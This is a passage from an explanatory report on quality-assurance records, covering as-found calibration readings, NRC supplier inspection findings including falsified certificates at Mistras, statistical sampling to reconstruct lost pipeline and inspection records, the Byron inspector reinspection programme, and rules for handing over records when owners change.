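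When the gauge goes back to the laboratory after a year, the technician should measure its error before adjusting it. This *as-found reading* is evidence about the parts the gauge has already measured. The technician then adjusts the gauge if necessary and measures the error again. This *as-left reading* is evidence about the parts the gauge will measure next. If a technician adjusts the gauge and records only the as-left reading, the certificate looks reassuring but contains no evidence about the past year's measurements.

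The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations back to a suitable reference, and an evaluation of the uncertainty. A calibration certificate must give the results before and after any adjustment or repair, but only "if available". A laboratory that adjusts an instrument before measuring it has no earlier result to report, so a customer who wants the as-found reading should ask for it in the order.

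The standard also requires the laboratory to keep technical records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work under similar conditions. The laboratory must keep these records for a period consistent with its contracts, but the standard sets no fixed number of years. If the laboratory's own equipment proves faulty, the laboratory must stop using it and examine the effect on earlier work.

Industry guidance accepted by the NRC lets nuclear suppliers rely on a calibration laboratory's accreditation to this standard instead of surveying the laboratory themselves, but they must still check that the laboratory is accredited. Applied Testing Services apparently meant to rely on accreditation for one supplier that did not have it. The NRC considered this minor because the supplier had passed an audit against the nuclear rules.

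### Which parts are in doubt?

The inspector measures 100 valve bodies a month with the factory's gauge, which passes its calibration in January 2023. In January 2025 the laboratory finds that the gauge reads 3 per cent high, so a wall of 9.8 mm shows as about 10.1 mm and passes. On a 10 mm wall the error is 0.3 mm, more than five times the total uncertainty in the table.

If the January 2024 certificate shows that the gauge was in tolerance when it arrived at the laboratory, the error probably began later, and 1,200 parts are in doubt. If the factory has lost that certificate, the last good result is from January 2023, and 2,400 parts are in doubt. The same 2,400 parts are in doubt if the certificate survives but gives only the as-left reading, because the gauge could have been wrong throughout 2023 until the laboratory corrected it.

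Most of these parts may be fine. If someone dropped the gauge in mid-December 2024, it mismeasured about 50 of them. If nobody actually calibrated it in January 2024 and it drifted steadily for two years, its error would have exceeded a tolerance of 1 per cent after eight months and it would have mismeasured 1,600 parts, though their walls could still be thick enough.

Finding the affected parts also depends on the inspection sheets, each of which has to give the gauge's number. If the factory has five identical gauges in equal use and the sheets don't show which one the inspector used, the 1,200 parts become 6,000 and the 2,400 become 12,000.

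Inspection sheets can reduce the number of parts that need more work just as much, if the inspector wrote down the thickness rather than a tick. A gauge that reads 3 per cent high shows 10.3 mm for a wall at the 10 mm minimum, so any part with a recorded reading of at least 10.3 mm was thick enough. If four-fifths of the parts had such readings, only 480 of the 2,400 would need more work. This holds only if the gauge's error was never worse than 3 per cent.

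### Getting the evidence back

The factory should first ask the calibration laboratory for its own copy of the January 2024 certificate. This costs almost nothing and can restore everything the factory lost, including the as-found reading if the technician took one. A copy straight from the laboratory would also expose a certificate forged at the factory. However, the laboratory may have closed or discarded its copy.

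Recalibrating the gauge now shows only today's error. If the gauge is accurate and nobody has adjusted or repaired it since the earlier measurements, those measurements are more believable. When the gauge is inaccurate, the factory can leave it unadjusted and check it again in six months. If the error has grown by another 0.75 percentage points, steady drift is a good explanation for the original 3 per cent error. If the error hasn't changed, a sudden knock is more likely, but its date is still unknown.

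A second gauge on the same production line can help to show when the first one went wrong. Suppose inspectors assigned parts to the two gauges at random, and true thickness varied by about 5 per cent from part to part. With 100 parts a month on each gauge, chance alone should make the monthly averages differ by only about 0.7 per cent, so a 3 per cent jump in one gauge's readings would stand out. The gauges need to be calibrated on different test blocks, because an error in a shared block would affect both and would not show up in the comparison. The method also fails where the operator uses the instrument to set a value. If he raises the pressure until the dial reads 1,000 psi, he will record 1,000 psi however wrong the dial is.

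The factory may have a better record than the lost certificate if the inspector measured a *check standard*, an object of known size kept for testing the gauge between calibrations. Suppose she measured a 10 mm block every morning and logged the result. If the log shows 10.0 mm until mid-August 2024 and 10.3 mm afterwards, only about 450 parts are in doubt, compared with 1,200 with a yearly certificate alone.

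Remeasuring the parts gives the most direct evidence, because a new measurement with a good gauge replaces the doubtful one. It can also show when the fault began. If the factory kept one part from each month, it can compare each part's new measurement with its old reading. As long as the error appeared once and then stayed, five comparisons are enough to find the month, because each one halves the remaining period. But most parts have gone to customers, and some tests destroy the part or measure something that changes in service.

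If the factory has scrapped the gauge, or a technician adjusted it without taking an as-found reading, no later calibration can recover the old error. The check standard, the second gauge and the retained parts can still help. If the factory has none of these, it can't use the 10.3 mm cut-off, because it doesn't know how large the error was. It can only estimate from similar gauges. If 2 in 100 fail their yearly calibration, there is roughly a 2 per cent chance that this one would have failed too, unless it was scrapped or adjusted for a particular reason. That estimate may be good enough for an ordinary valve. For a valve that has to work in a reactor accident, the owner would probably want to measure the wall again.

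### What NRC inspectors found

According to the NRC's *Vendor Inspection Report of Hanna Cylinders* (2024), Hanna, a Wisconsin company that supplies nuclear plants, learned in June 2023 that two of its ring gauges were out of tolerance. A ring gauge checks the outside of a round part. Hanna replaced both gauges but did not search for the parts they had measured, although its procedure called for such a review.

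When inspectors asked about the gauges in January 2024, Hanna found that it had used one of them on a safety-related item shipped in July 2022. The inspectors could not determine whether the gauge was out of tolerance by then. An as-found reading within tolerance from any date between the shipment and June 2023 would probably have cleared the item.

Hanna had also lost a caliper without reviewing what it had measured. The inspectors noted high staff turnover in recent years but did not blame it for the calibration problems. The calibration records they sampled gave "the as-found or as-left conditions", so some may have lacked the as-found reading, which is the only one that helps show whether parts already shipped were measured correctly.

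The NRC's *Vendor Inspection Report of ASCO L.P.* (2024) says that nobody had ever calibrated the load cell (a force sensor) that ASCO, a valve maker in South Carolina, used to test the strength of a laser weld. Because there was no earlier calibration to rely on, every result from the load cell was in doubt, back to its first day of use. ASCO had not done the test at all for one of the two valve assemblies that needed it.

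ASCO staff also tested soldered joints by hanging a weight marked "8 pounds" that nobody had weighed. This is much easier to fix, because a metal weight hardly changes and weighing it today gives good evidence about earlier tests. Calibrating a load cell today gives weaker evidence, since the cell can drift or be damaged by an overload.

Flowserve, a pump maker in California, used an uncalibrated meter to monitor the purity of the water it used to clean and pressure-test safety-related parts, according to the NRC's *Inspection Report of Flowserve Corporation Pump Division* (2025). Flowserve also sent water to an outside laboratory, whose results might have served as a check on the meter. But it had never assessed the laboratory's quality controls, so those results were doubtful too.

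The NRC told all three companies to find out whether the problems affected other safety-related parts and to reply in writing within 30 days. Hanna and ASCO opened corrective action reports. Hanna put every issue from the inspection into a single report, which the inspectors thought would make the individual issues hard to track.

Findings like these can stay open for years. In September 2025 the NRC closed a 2021 finding against an Alabama laboratory that had since changed its name (NRC, *Inspection Report of Element Materials Technology*, 2025). The laboratory had checked a supplier of calibration services only remotely, when it should have visited.

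The NRC reported that its 13 supplier inspections in fiscal year 2025 led to eight findings, some under Criterion XII, the rule on measuring equipment. The NRC did not regard the findings as an industry trend. Its older list of Criterion XII findings has an entry for Creusot Forge from August 2009, almost seven years before Areva reported the forge's altered test results. The entry does not describe the fault, so the fault may have been unrelated to the altered results.

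### Ten years of false certificates

The case of Mistras, an inspection company, shows how much can be recovered when the calibrations never took place. Mistras tested the equipment that lifts the heads off reactor vessels, using acoustic emission instruments, which pick up the faint sounds a growing crack makes under load. The manufacturer specified yearly calibration. According to an NRC order in the Federal Register (2024), two employees created false certificates from about 2011 to 2021 to hide that Mistras was not doing it.

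The Justice Department counted 15 false certificates, which went to plant owners 29 times. An external audit exposed them in 2021. The NRC's *Operations Center Report* (2023) names 18 affected plants. Mistras had 60 days to evaluate the problem or send the NRC an interim report, but the report arrived 28 months after the discovery.

Mistras dismissed those responsible and had the manufacturer calibrate the instruments. In its presentation to the NRC, *Predecisional Enforcement Conference* (2023), the company said it had sent customers details of every affected job it knew of, and that no customer had reported safety consequences or asked for a retest. It said it had consulted industry groups and some customers and concluded that there was no safety risk.

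These facts don't establish that conclusion, though it may well be right. The manufacturer's calibration shows the instruments' condition after the fraud came to light, not in 2014. Customers may have had other reasons not to ask for a retest, such as a more recent test of the same equipment. The NRC had also found the company's evaluation inadequate because its procedure lacked accurate criteria for deciding whether a defect existed.

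The files for each job might contain better evidence. Technicians commonly check acoustic sensors on site by snapping a pencil lead against the metal, which makes a fairly repeatable sound. If Mistras's technicians did this and recorded the results, those notes would be check-standard data from the day of each test. They would not replace a full calibration, but they could show whether the sensors were responding normally.

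The NRC agreed not to fine Mistras in return for commitments that also bind any buyer of the division that serves nuclear plants. After an inspection in May 2025, the NRC closed its earlier findings about the company's evaluation and late reporting because Mistras had filed the overdue reports and corrected its procedures, according to the agency's *Vendor Inspection Report of Mistras Services* (2025).

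## How can missing records be reconstructed?

The factory with the doubtful gauge would first ask the calibration laboratory for its copy of the certificate, and would remeasure parts only if that failed. An investigator looking for the lost film of weld 14 would follow a similar order, starting with cheap searches for the original evidence before moving to expensive tests that replace it. The result is a *reconstructed record*, a record made later from copies, tests or testimony to replace a missing one.

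| Method | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copies held by suppliers, customers, insurers or regulators | The original result | Whether the original was honest |
| Invoices, shift logs and other indirect documents | That somebody probably did the work | The result |
| Sworn statements | Normal practice, and what old labels mean | Exact readings from years ago |
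| Tests on the item | Its condition today | What happened to it earlier |
| Tests on a sample | The likely share of bad items in a group | Whether one particular item is bad |
| Full-load proof test | That every loaded part held on that day | How long it will go on holding |
| Derating or replacement | Nothing new about the old item, but the owner relies on it less | Whether the old item was sound |

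The order isn't strict. If a crew has already dug up a pipe to repair it, testing the steel then may cost less than searching an archive, and the pipe may not be exposed again for decades.

### Copies, invoices and memories

Finding a copy is best because it can restore the original result. A workshop may have sent a set of weld films to the customer or the insurer, and a regulator may hold papers filed for another purpose. According to Flying's *I Lost My Logbook. What Now?*, US pilots who lose their logbooks can ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for their old medical and certificate applications, which show their experience on the day of each application. If an endorsement, such as the one for flying tailwheel aircraft, isn't on the last form, the pilot has to earn it again.

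An investigator who finds two copies of a record should compare them before using either. For the Gravelines 5 steam generator, Creusot Forge sent out an altered report, and the true results were in its own archive.

Without a copy, the investigator can look for signs that the test took place. Radiography produces paperwork outside the quality file, such as an invoice for film or a log of when the radiation source left its store. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody radiographed weld 14. Suppose also that the log would have a 90 per cent chance of containing an entry for that vessel if the test took place, and a 5 per cent chance if it didn't, because the crew might have been testing another weld. Finding the entry multiplies the odds by 90/5, or 18, which raises the chance of a test from 50 to about 95 per cent. The entry doesn't show that the weld passed.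 An invoice for repairs the following week would suggest that it failed, and the absence of one is mild evidence that it passed.

People who were there when the records were made can help most by explaining the papers that survive. Areva's employees confirmed what the pairs of lines on the Creusot files meant, and a retired inspector could explain her filing labels in one phone call. Memory is much less reliable for exact readings, so PHMSA, the pipeline regulator, wants sworn statements to date from the time of the work.

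### Testing pipe when a crew digs it up

If the search fails and weld 14 is still accessible, the owner can radiograph it again. Cavities in steel don't heal, so a clean film would mean the weld almost certainly had none when it was new. A crack on the film would be harder to interpret, because it may have formed in service.

Pipeline operators need a more systematic method, because one company may lack records for hundreds of miles of buried pipe. Section 192.607 of Title 49 of the US Code of Federal Regulations has set one out since July 2020. eCFR's *Verification of Pipeline Material Properties and Attributes*, current to 7 August 2026, lists no amendment after the October 2019 rule that created the section. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2019), the notice announcing that rule, cites the San Bruno rupture as one reason for it.

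Where pipeline rules call for traceable, verifiable and complete records of a pipe's diameter, wall thickness, seam type and grade, an operator that lacks them must write procedures for establishing those properties by testing. Staff test pipe that is above ground, and they test buried pipe when a crew exposes it for another reason, such as maintenance or a closer look at a suspected flaw, so the operator doesn't have to dig up the line just for testing. The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) calls this an "opportunistic" method.

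At each location, technicians can cut out a length of pipe for laboratory testing or estimate its strength on site without cutting it. For on-site tests, US federal regulations require at least ten strength readings, taken at five or more places in at least two quarters of the pipe's circumference. One common tool presses a small, hard tip into the surface several times, and software calculates the strength from the steel's response. An expert must have validated the method by comparing it with destructive tests on pipe of similar grade and age. The operator must also calibrate the equipment and make a conservative allowance for error.

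Validating a measuring tool matters more than taking many readings with it. Averaging ten readings reduces random error by a factor of √10, or about three, but does not reduce an error that all ten share. If a tool reads 8 per cent high on steel from the 1950s, the average will too, and only a comparison with destructive tests can reveal the error.

PG&E made this comparison on a large scale after San Bruno. Kornuta, Corbin and Veloo, who work for PG&E and its consultant Exponent, describe more than 430 laboratory strength tests and 2,700 indentation measurements on over 90 pipe samples, the oldest from the 1930s. They fitted a line relating the field readings to the laboratory results and calculated how far a new measurement might fall from it. In an invented example, if the readings on a pipe indicate a strength of 55,000 psi and 95 per cent of results fall within 6,000 psi of the line,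 a cautious operator would use 49,000 psi. PG&E's standard plan is 30 readings per location, three times the legal minimum, because taking extra readings on site is much easier than discovering they are needed after the crew has filled in the hole.

Field methods differ in quality. According to St. Germain, the consultants Kiefner & Associates compared another firm's on-site tests with laboratory results in 2013 and concluded that the tests were fit only for purposes such as comparing grades.

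An operator with many similar segments can test a sample of them. It first sorts the pipe into groups that share a wall thickness, grade and manufacturing process, with dates of manufacture and construction no more than two years apart. An operator who needs this rule may not know the grade or the dates. St. Germain explains that pipe with no known properties can start in a single group, and the operator moves segments to other groups as tests reveal their properties. A wrong record does more damage here than a blank one. PG&E's files would have put the San Bruno segment in a group of seamless X42 pipe, and good results from other pipe in the group would have made the segment seem fine.

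Within each group, the operator tests the pipe at every suitable excavation until it has completed one test per mile, or 150 tests if the group is longer than 150 miles. If a result contradicts the assumed properties, the operator must expand the sample, using statistics designed to give at least 95 per cent confidence that those properties are valid. It must also notify PHMSA 90 days in advance. The rule doesn't specify what share of the pipe can differ from the assumed properties before they count as invalid, so the 95 per cent has no precise meaning until the operator chooses a share.

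The operator must keep the test results for the life of the pipeline. It can't use them to claim a higher grade than its records show, unless the grade is unknown and it has been assuming the default strength of 24,000 psi. This limit stops companies from raising the pressure in a line because a few samples tested well, but it also means that an operator that has lost every record can gain more from a good test than one whose records show a weak grade.

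Section 192.607 has no deadline for filling gaps in records. A related section on confirming pressure limits does have deadlines, which Kornuta and colleagues give as July 2028 for half of the affected mileage and July 2035 for the rest, with extra time for some segments. In 2019 PHMSA estimated that the two requirements together would cost the whole industry about $26 million to $28 million a year.

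### How much does a clean sample prove?

Suppose a share p of the pipe in a group is weaker than the operator assumes, and the operator tests n places at random. The chance that none of the tests finds weak pipe is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 tests, this is close to 3/n.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the defective share |
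|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 150 | 2.0% |

The pipeline rule requires the least evidence for small groups. A three-mile group needs only three excavations, and three good results are compatible with more than half of the pipe being weak. A 150-mile group needs 150 excavations, and if all the results are good, the upper bound on the weak share falls to 2 per cent. A 1,500-mile group also needs only 150, but the evidence is about as strong, because the precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the group.

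To be 95 per cent confident that no more than 5 per cent of the pipe is weak, an operator needs 59 tests with no failures or 93 with one. An operator that plans on 59 tests and finds one failure can't just add another 34, because that would give a bad group two chances to pass. A group in which 5 per cent of the pipe is weak would then pass about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of just under 5. The operator should decide how it will expand the sample before it sees any results.

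All these figures assume that the operator chose the places at random, but crews dig where an inspection tool has found signs of corrosion or where a fitting needs replacing. This does no harm if the weak pipe is spread evenly along the line. But if 5 per cent of a group is salvaged pipe under one housing estate, where nobody has ever needed to dig, 150 good results from elsewhere are no evidence about the estate, although the formula still gives a bound of 2 per cent. The bias can also go the other way. If the same careless crew laid poor steel and damaged its coating, crews looking for corrosion will dig up the worst pipe. An operator could check for either bias by adding a few sites chosen with a random number generator and comparing the results.

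### Checking the inspectors at Byron

At the Byron nuclear station in Illinois, the inspection records existed, but the inspectors who signed them might not have been qualified. Fitzgerald (1985) reproduces the appeal decision in *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*. In early 1982, an NRC team found faults in how the plant's contractors had assessed and certified their inspectors. The team found no serious construction defects, but unqualified inspectors might have missed some. The owner, Commonwealth Edison, therefore had properly certified inspectors repeat a sample of the earlier inspections.

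The company listed each contractor's inspectors in order of certification and picked the first, then every fifth one after that. NRC staff testified in July 1984 that the agency's resident inspector chose two to four more for each contractor. New inspectors rechecked whatever they could still reach of each selected inspector's first 90 days of work, when the effects of poor training should have been most obvious.

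An inspector passed if the second check agreed with at least 95 per cent of his decisions on objective matters, such as dimensions. For the visual examination of welds, which takes more judgement, the pass mark was 90 per cent. If he failed, the company rechecked his work from the next 90 days. If he failed again, it rechecked all of his remaining work of that kind and enlarged the sample of inspectors by up to half.

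The legal dispute narrowed to three contractors, Hatfield Electric, Hunter Corporation and Pittsburgh Testing Laboratory. The company rechecked 179,407 items that had been inspected by just over a quarter of their 255 inspectors. It could not rely on examining the inspectors themselves, because 57 to 61 per cent of each contractor's inspectors had already left the site.

Every inspector in the sample passed on objective matters, but five scored below 90 per cent on welds. Four of the five had done no later weld inspections, so the company checked substitute inspectors instead. The substitutes passed, but their results are not evidence about the inspectors they replaced. The fifth, from Pittsburgh Testing, also failed on his second 90 days of work. The company then rechecked the rest of his accessible work and added to the sample every colleague who had inspected accessible welds. All of those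 colleagues passed.

Sargent & Lundy, the engineering firm that had designed the plant, evaluated the faults found in the second checks and concluded that none was significant for the design. The plant's opponents wanted an independent firm to evaluate the faults, but the appeal board found no evidence that Sargent & Lundy's judgements were flawed or biased.

The licensing board had refused an operating licence in January 1984, before the final results were available. An appeal board agreed that the doubts about the inspectors justified withholding a licence but told the licensing board to consider the complete programme. On 16 October 1984 the licensing board found reasonable assurance that the inspectors were competent, judged the quality of Hatfield's and Hunter's work adequate, and authorised the licences. The appeal board upheld the ruling on 20 December.

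The large number of items makes the evidence about competence look stronger than it was. Hatfield's 67,245 objective items came from only 17 inspectors, and thousands of good decisions by one inspector are little evidence of his colleagues' competence. If the 17 had been a random sample and all had passed, the upper bound on the share of incompetent inspectors would be about 16 per cent, or somewhat less because the 17 were a good part of the workforce. NRC staff said that the sample was "not statistically conceived" but rested on engineering judgement. The resident inspector probably made the test harder to pass by adding people whose qualifications looked suspect.

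A more serious weakness is that the company rechecked only items that the first inspector had approved. If 3 per cent of the items were faulty and an inspector approved everything without looking, the second check would agree with him 97 per cent of the time and he would pass. William Forney, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at Byron, made a related point, according to a ruling that NRC staff drafted for the board (NRC, 1984). He thought good construction and a strong design were as likely as competent inspectors to explain the lack of serious missed faults, though he called his disagreement with his colleagues "miniscule". Another official, D. W. Hayes, had written in a memorandum that the programme revealed little about the inspectors' capability, but he later said he had meant that it was not conclusive.

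So the programme was better evidence about the plant than about the inspectors. The appeal board had asked mainly about the inspectors, but people living near Byron presumably cared more about the plant.

Dev Kochhar, a human factors specialist who testified for the opponents, argued that inspectors become bored and careless, so their first 90 days would show them at their best. The licensing board replied that the question was whether they had been properly trained at the start. That answers the complaint about certification, but not the concern about a weld that a bored inspector approved in his third year. Kochhar's evidence was thin because his experiments had lasted no more than two or three hours.

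The programme also left much of the work unchecked. In the draft ruling, NRC staff estimated that about 80 per cent of Hatfield's inspections could be repeated, 70 per cent of Hunter's, and well under half of those by Pittsburgh Testing, which had mainly tested soil and concrete. Some of Hatfield's supports were behind fire seals, and removing the seals could have damaged the cables inside. For certain structural bolts, the original inspector had to check only a random tenth and did not have to record which ones, so nobody could repeat the check.

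The second checks had also covered too few examples of some of Hatfield's work, including the bolting of electrical conduit supports. The company inspected more of that work and reported the results in its *Supplement to Report on the Byron QC Inspector Reinspection Program*.

NRC staff argued that the results also applied to the hidden work because much of it was similar to the work the company had rechecked. This argument is persuasive for a weld behind a fire seal but much less so for soil, as the staff partly conceded. For Pittsburgh Testing, the staff also relied on Commonwealth Edison's audits and their own inspections during construction.

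### Loading every part at once

Sampling is a poor way to find one bad piece. If the six pups at San Bruno were each about four feet long, they took up 24 feet of Line 132. A test at one random point in the mile of pipe containing them would have had about a 1 in 220 chance of hitting one. A hydrostatic test to 500 psi would have loaded all six at once, even if the drawings were wrong, and the NTSB thought such a test would probably have revealed the defects.

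A proof test also limits the size of any crack that survives it. In the simplest model of brittle fracture, the stress that breaks a part is proportional to 1/√a, where a is the size of the crack. A crack that just survives at 500 psi must therefore grow to about 1.56 times its size, or (500/400)², before it can burst the pipe at 400 psi. To convert that margin into years, the operator needs to know how fast cracks grow in that line, which the test doesn't measure.

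The operator has to shut the line down for the test, and a weak pipe may burst during it. For some dangers no such test exists. Engineers can't subject an old building to a real earthquake to see whether it stands, and filling a tank with water for a day doesn't show how its welds will hold up to forty years of corrosive waste.

If nobody can run a suitable test, or the results are poor, the owner can lower the operating limit or replace the item. Replacement is often the most expensive choice, but only replacement gives the owner a full set of original records.

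### Aircraft with lost logbooks

Aircraft owners go through many of the same steps when they lose maintenance records. The FAA (2025) describes these steps in a circular that replaced one from 1998. The circular isn't legally binding, but the FAA warns in it that missing records can invalidate an aircraft's airworthiness certificate.

The owner must first establish how many hours the airframe has flown, using any other documents that show flying time, including the records of repair shops and individual mechanics. If gaps remain, the owner may put a notarised statement in the new logbook, describing the loss and giving a best estimate of the hours. PHMSA is stricter about sworn statements. The difference seems reasonable where the total is used mainly to schedule routine maintenance, because a small error moves the due date only slightly.

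An estimate of hours can't show whether an earlier owner complied with airworthiness directives, which are orders to correct a known unsafe condition. A mechanic may have to inspect the aircraft in detail to find out, and in some cases must redo the required work. Redoing it can be expensive, but it produces a reliable record.

The FAA is strictest about life-limited parts, including many turbine discs, which owners must retire after a fixed number of hours, flights or years. It accepts only the actual record since such a part was new. An inspection can't replace that record, because fatigue can use up much of a metal part's life before a crack is large enough for an inspector to find. An owner without the record may therefore have to scrap a sound disc.

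### What inspection can't recover

A disc's load history and a pipe's past pressure cycles are lost for good unless somebody recorded them. An engineer can look for cracks and estimate the remaining life from a pessimistic guess about past loads, but that guess may be wrong.

Testing steel can recover only part of its heat treatment history. A laboratory can measure the steel's hardness and examine its grain, which shows how the treatment turned out at that spot. It usually can't tell how many treatments there were or how long each lasted. Reviewers learned of the third heat treatment on the two Millstone shells by comparing documents.

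A weld also doesn't show who made it unless the welder stamped it. An investigator who finds one bad weld needs the welder's name to find their other work. Without the name, she may have to suspect every weld from that workshop. The NTSB had a similar problem when it investigated the Boeing door plug.

Finally, some work becomes impossible to reach and inspect. Once Hanford's black cells close, or builders have put a reactor on compacted soil, the owner has to rely on similar work elsewhere, any proof test still possible, and monitoring for leaks or movement.

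A reconstructed record should have a label that makes such gaps obvious. The FAA has a good model in its instructions for correcting the form that approves a repaired part for return to service. The corrected form must give the number and date of the original and state that it does not cover the part's condition. The issuer must keep both versions, and a computer system should not overwrite the first. If somebody could still reach weld 14, the label on its new record might read:

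> This is a reconstructed record, made on 9 November 2026 and based on an ultrasonic test of 6 November 2026. It replaces the 1987 radiograph of weld 14, which was not found in a search of the owner's and workshop's files. The original result, the examiner and any repairs are unknown.

The label should give the date the new record was made, not the date of the lost test. A backdated sheet may contain accurate numbers, but a later reader can't tell it from one of the false certificates at Mistras. The label should also name the sources, so readers can see whether two reconstructed records came from the same list. If the original film turns up, the owner should keep both records, because comparing them is the best available test of how well the reconstruction worked.

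## What must be handed over when an owner or a key person changes?

Regulators have tried four ways to make sure records are handed over, so that nobody has to reconstruct them. They can refuse to approve a change of owner until the records have been transferred, require the seller to pass them on, name someone to take them if the keeper disappears, or require whoever runs the equipment to keep them for as long as it is in use. Rules about handing over a key person's knowledge work differently.

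### Consent withheld until the records move

A US company needs a licence to use radioactive material, such as the sources used to radiograph welds. It can't transfer control of that licence without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Beardsley, Chidakel and colleagues (2016) explain the process in *Consolidated Guidance About Materials Licenses*, the NRC's guide to changes of control and bankruptcies.

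The NRC will not authorise a change of licensee until the new licensee has all the records about decommissioning, radiation doses to the public, and waste disposal, including spills and burials on the site. If the licence is ending, the records go to the NRC instead. Before a sale is a good time to ask for the records, because the seller wants the deal to go through and its staff are still there to search for them. A year later, the buyer may have nobody to ask where an old waste drum is buried.

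The NRC defines control as the authority to decide when and how to use the licence. A sale of shares therefore needs the NRC's consent only if it changes who has that authority.

Licensees don't have to hand over their records of radioactive releases if they used only sealed sources that never leaked, or unsealed material with a half-life under 120 days. The second exemption makes sense because less than 0.1 per cent of the material is left after ten half-lives, which is at most about 40 months.

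The licensee must also report whether its routine checks, such as leak tests and physical inventories, are up to date and will still be on the day of the transfer. If not, it must explain why and what it will do about it. The buyer must either adopt all the seller's commitments to the NRC or describe its own programme for complying with the licence. It should also accept responsibility for any open inspection findings, unless the seller agrees to close them first or the buyer proposes another arrangement.

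If the radiation safety officer or another key person is changing, the NRC asks for details of the replacement's training and experience. These details show whether the replacement is qualified, but not whether their predecessor explained the files, so an application could be complete even if the only person who understood the labels on the boxes had left.

The guidance applies to materials licences, including those for nuclear fuel factories, but not to reactors or waste disposal sites. It also protects only the records it lists, which do not include weld films.

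The NRC requires confirmation that the listed records have been transferred, but much of the reply that the guidance suggests is a promise. The licensee promises to transfer the records and describes how and when it will do so, and the buyer promises to keep them. Oklahoma licenses most such material itself under an agreement with the NRC. Oklahoma DEQ's similar checklist, *Information Needed for Transfer of Control*, requires the applicant to confirm that the decommissioning records "will be transferred". An official who receives only these statements can't tell whether any records are missing. An index signed by both companies would be better evidence.

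NRC staff send back incomplete applications. On 12 July 2022, C&H Engineering and Surveying asked the agency to amend its licence to reflect a change of control. Two weeks later, an NRC licensing assistant replied that the request was incomplete and attached the guidance. The company sent the extra information two days later, according to the emails in Schaible (2022), *NRC License Number*. The quick reply suggests that the company had left out statements about its programme rather than records that someone had to find in an archive.

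In June 2000 the NRC also proposed an $8,800 civil penalty against Bass Energy of West Virginia, according to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Materials Licensees*. Bass had twice transferred control of licensed material to unlicensed companies without written consent, and had also failed to keep material secure. The penalty was not for missing records. The case is some evidence that the NRC enforces the consent requirement, but neither case shows that new owners receive complete files.

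### A duty on the seller

The seller of a US-registered aircraft must give the buyer certain maintenance records at the time of sale, under the federal rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Transfer of maintenance records*. No official has to approve the transfer. Airlines have the same duty to hand over records under a separate section.

An aircraft's owner must keep its status records and pass them on with the aircraft, according to the eCFR's *Maintenance records*. These records give the hours the airframe has flown, the current status of inspections and life-limited parts, and how the owner complied with each airworthiness directive. Work records describe each maintenance job and carry the date and the signature of the person who approved the aircraft for return to service. The owner may discard them after a year, or once the work is repeated or superseded. Airlines must keep the records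 of the last complete overhaul until they do an equivalent one, according to the eCFR.

A buyer can therefore lawfully receive a list that records an earlier owner's compliance with a directive in 2015, and the method used, without the sheet the mechanic signed. The equivalent for weld 14 would be an index entry marked "radiographed, passed" without the film. If a clerk made a mistake in the list, it would be passed on to every later owner.

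Buyers have a strong financial reason to ask for more than this minimum, because a turbine disc with a gap in its history may be worth no more than scrap. They can refuse to pay until the papers arrive, which probably does more to keep aircraft records together than the threat of a penalty. Withholding payment would work less well for a buried pipe or a sealed tank, which a buyer can't easily reject after buying the whole plant.

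The buyer may receive the records in plain language or in coded form, provided the FAA accepts how the coded form preserves and retrieves the information. The buyer may also let the seller keep the work records. This is convenient when an airline sells one of fifty similar aircraft whose records share a database, but the buyer must still produce the records if the FAA or NTSB asks for them. If the airline later goes bankrupt, the buyer may be responsible for records it can't get.

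### A named holder if the keeper disappears

A duty on the seller is hard to enforce once the seller no longer exists, so some rules name the person who must take the records.

Drug companies often pay an outside laboratory to test a new drug on animals, and the raw data stay in the laboratory's archive. If the laboratory goes out of business, it must transfer the data and documentation to the archive of the company that commissioned the study (the sponsor). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must receive written notice of the transfer. The rule, as published on the legal website FindLaw, also covers equipment calibration and maintenance records. If the same rule applied to tank-making and the workshop that made weld 14 closed, the densitometer records would go to the tank's owner.

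The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule, also on FindLaw, that covers companies that store archives for others, so it also applies when a laboratory survives but the warehouse holding its data fails. Under the laboratory principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the archive goes to the sponsor only if the failed laboratory has no legal successor, so a company that buys the laboratory would normally keep the archive.

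A sponsor is likely to look after the records, because it may need them to defend its product. But it also has a stake in what they show, and if the laboratory closes, it may hold the only copy of an unwelcome result. The FDA at least learns from the notice where the archive went.

The duty to keep these studies can also end decades before patients stop taking the drug. The FDA rule sets several possible periods and requires only the shortest. Suppose a company submits a study in January 2020 to support a marketing application, and the FDA approves the drug in January 2021. One period ends five years after submission, in January 2025, and another ends two years after approval, in January 2023. The laboratory may therefore discard the data in January 2023, unless another rule requires it to keep them.

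The makers of some medical devices choose who will keep their monitoring records if they close. A company that the FDA has ordered to monitor a device after sale must notify the agency within 30 days of deciding to close and identify who will keep the records and where, according to the eCFR's *If I go out of business, what must I do?*. The FDA then knows whom to ask for the records, although the new keeper may be no more likely to last than the company that closed.

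Under Article 36 of REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, a company must keep the information it needs for its duties for at least ten years after it last made, imported, supplied or used a substance (*Obligation to keep information*, 2020). If the company closes or transfers its operations, the duty passes to the liquidator or to whoever takes over responsibility for marketing the substance. The United Kingdom has kept the same clause in its own version of the law. Giving the duty to the liquidator makes sense because the liquidator controls the building and the files once the managers have gone. But a liquidator wants to finish the job, and somebody has to pay for years of storage afterwards.

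### Who counts as a successor?

Records of workers' exposure to toxic substances may have to last for decades, because some cancers take that long to appear. The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires employers to keep exposure records for at least 30 years and most medical records for the length of employment plus 30 years. Under OSHA's *Access to employee exposure and medical records*, an employer that is ceasing to do business must transfer the records to its successor, which must receive and maintain them.

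Companies have disagreed about who counts as a successor. At NASA's Kennedy Space Center, contractors changed while many workers kept the same jobs. Some new contractors said they were not successors because they had not bought the old contractor's business. They wanted to give the workers new baseline hearing tests.

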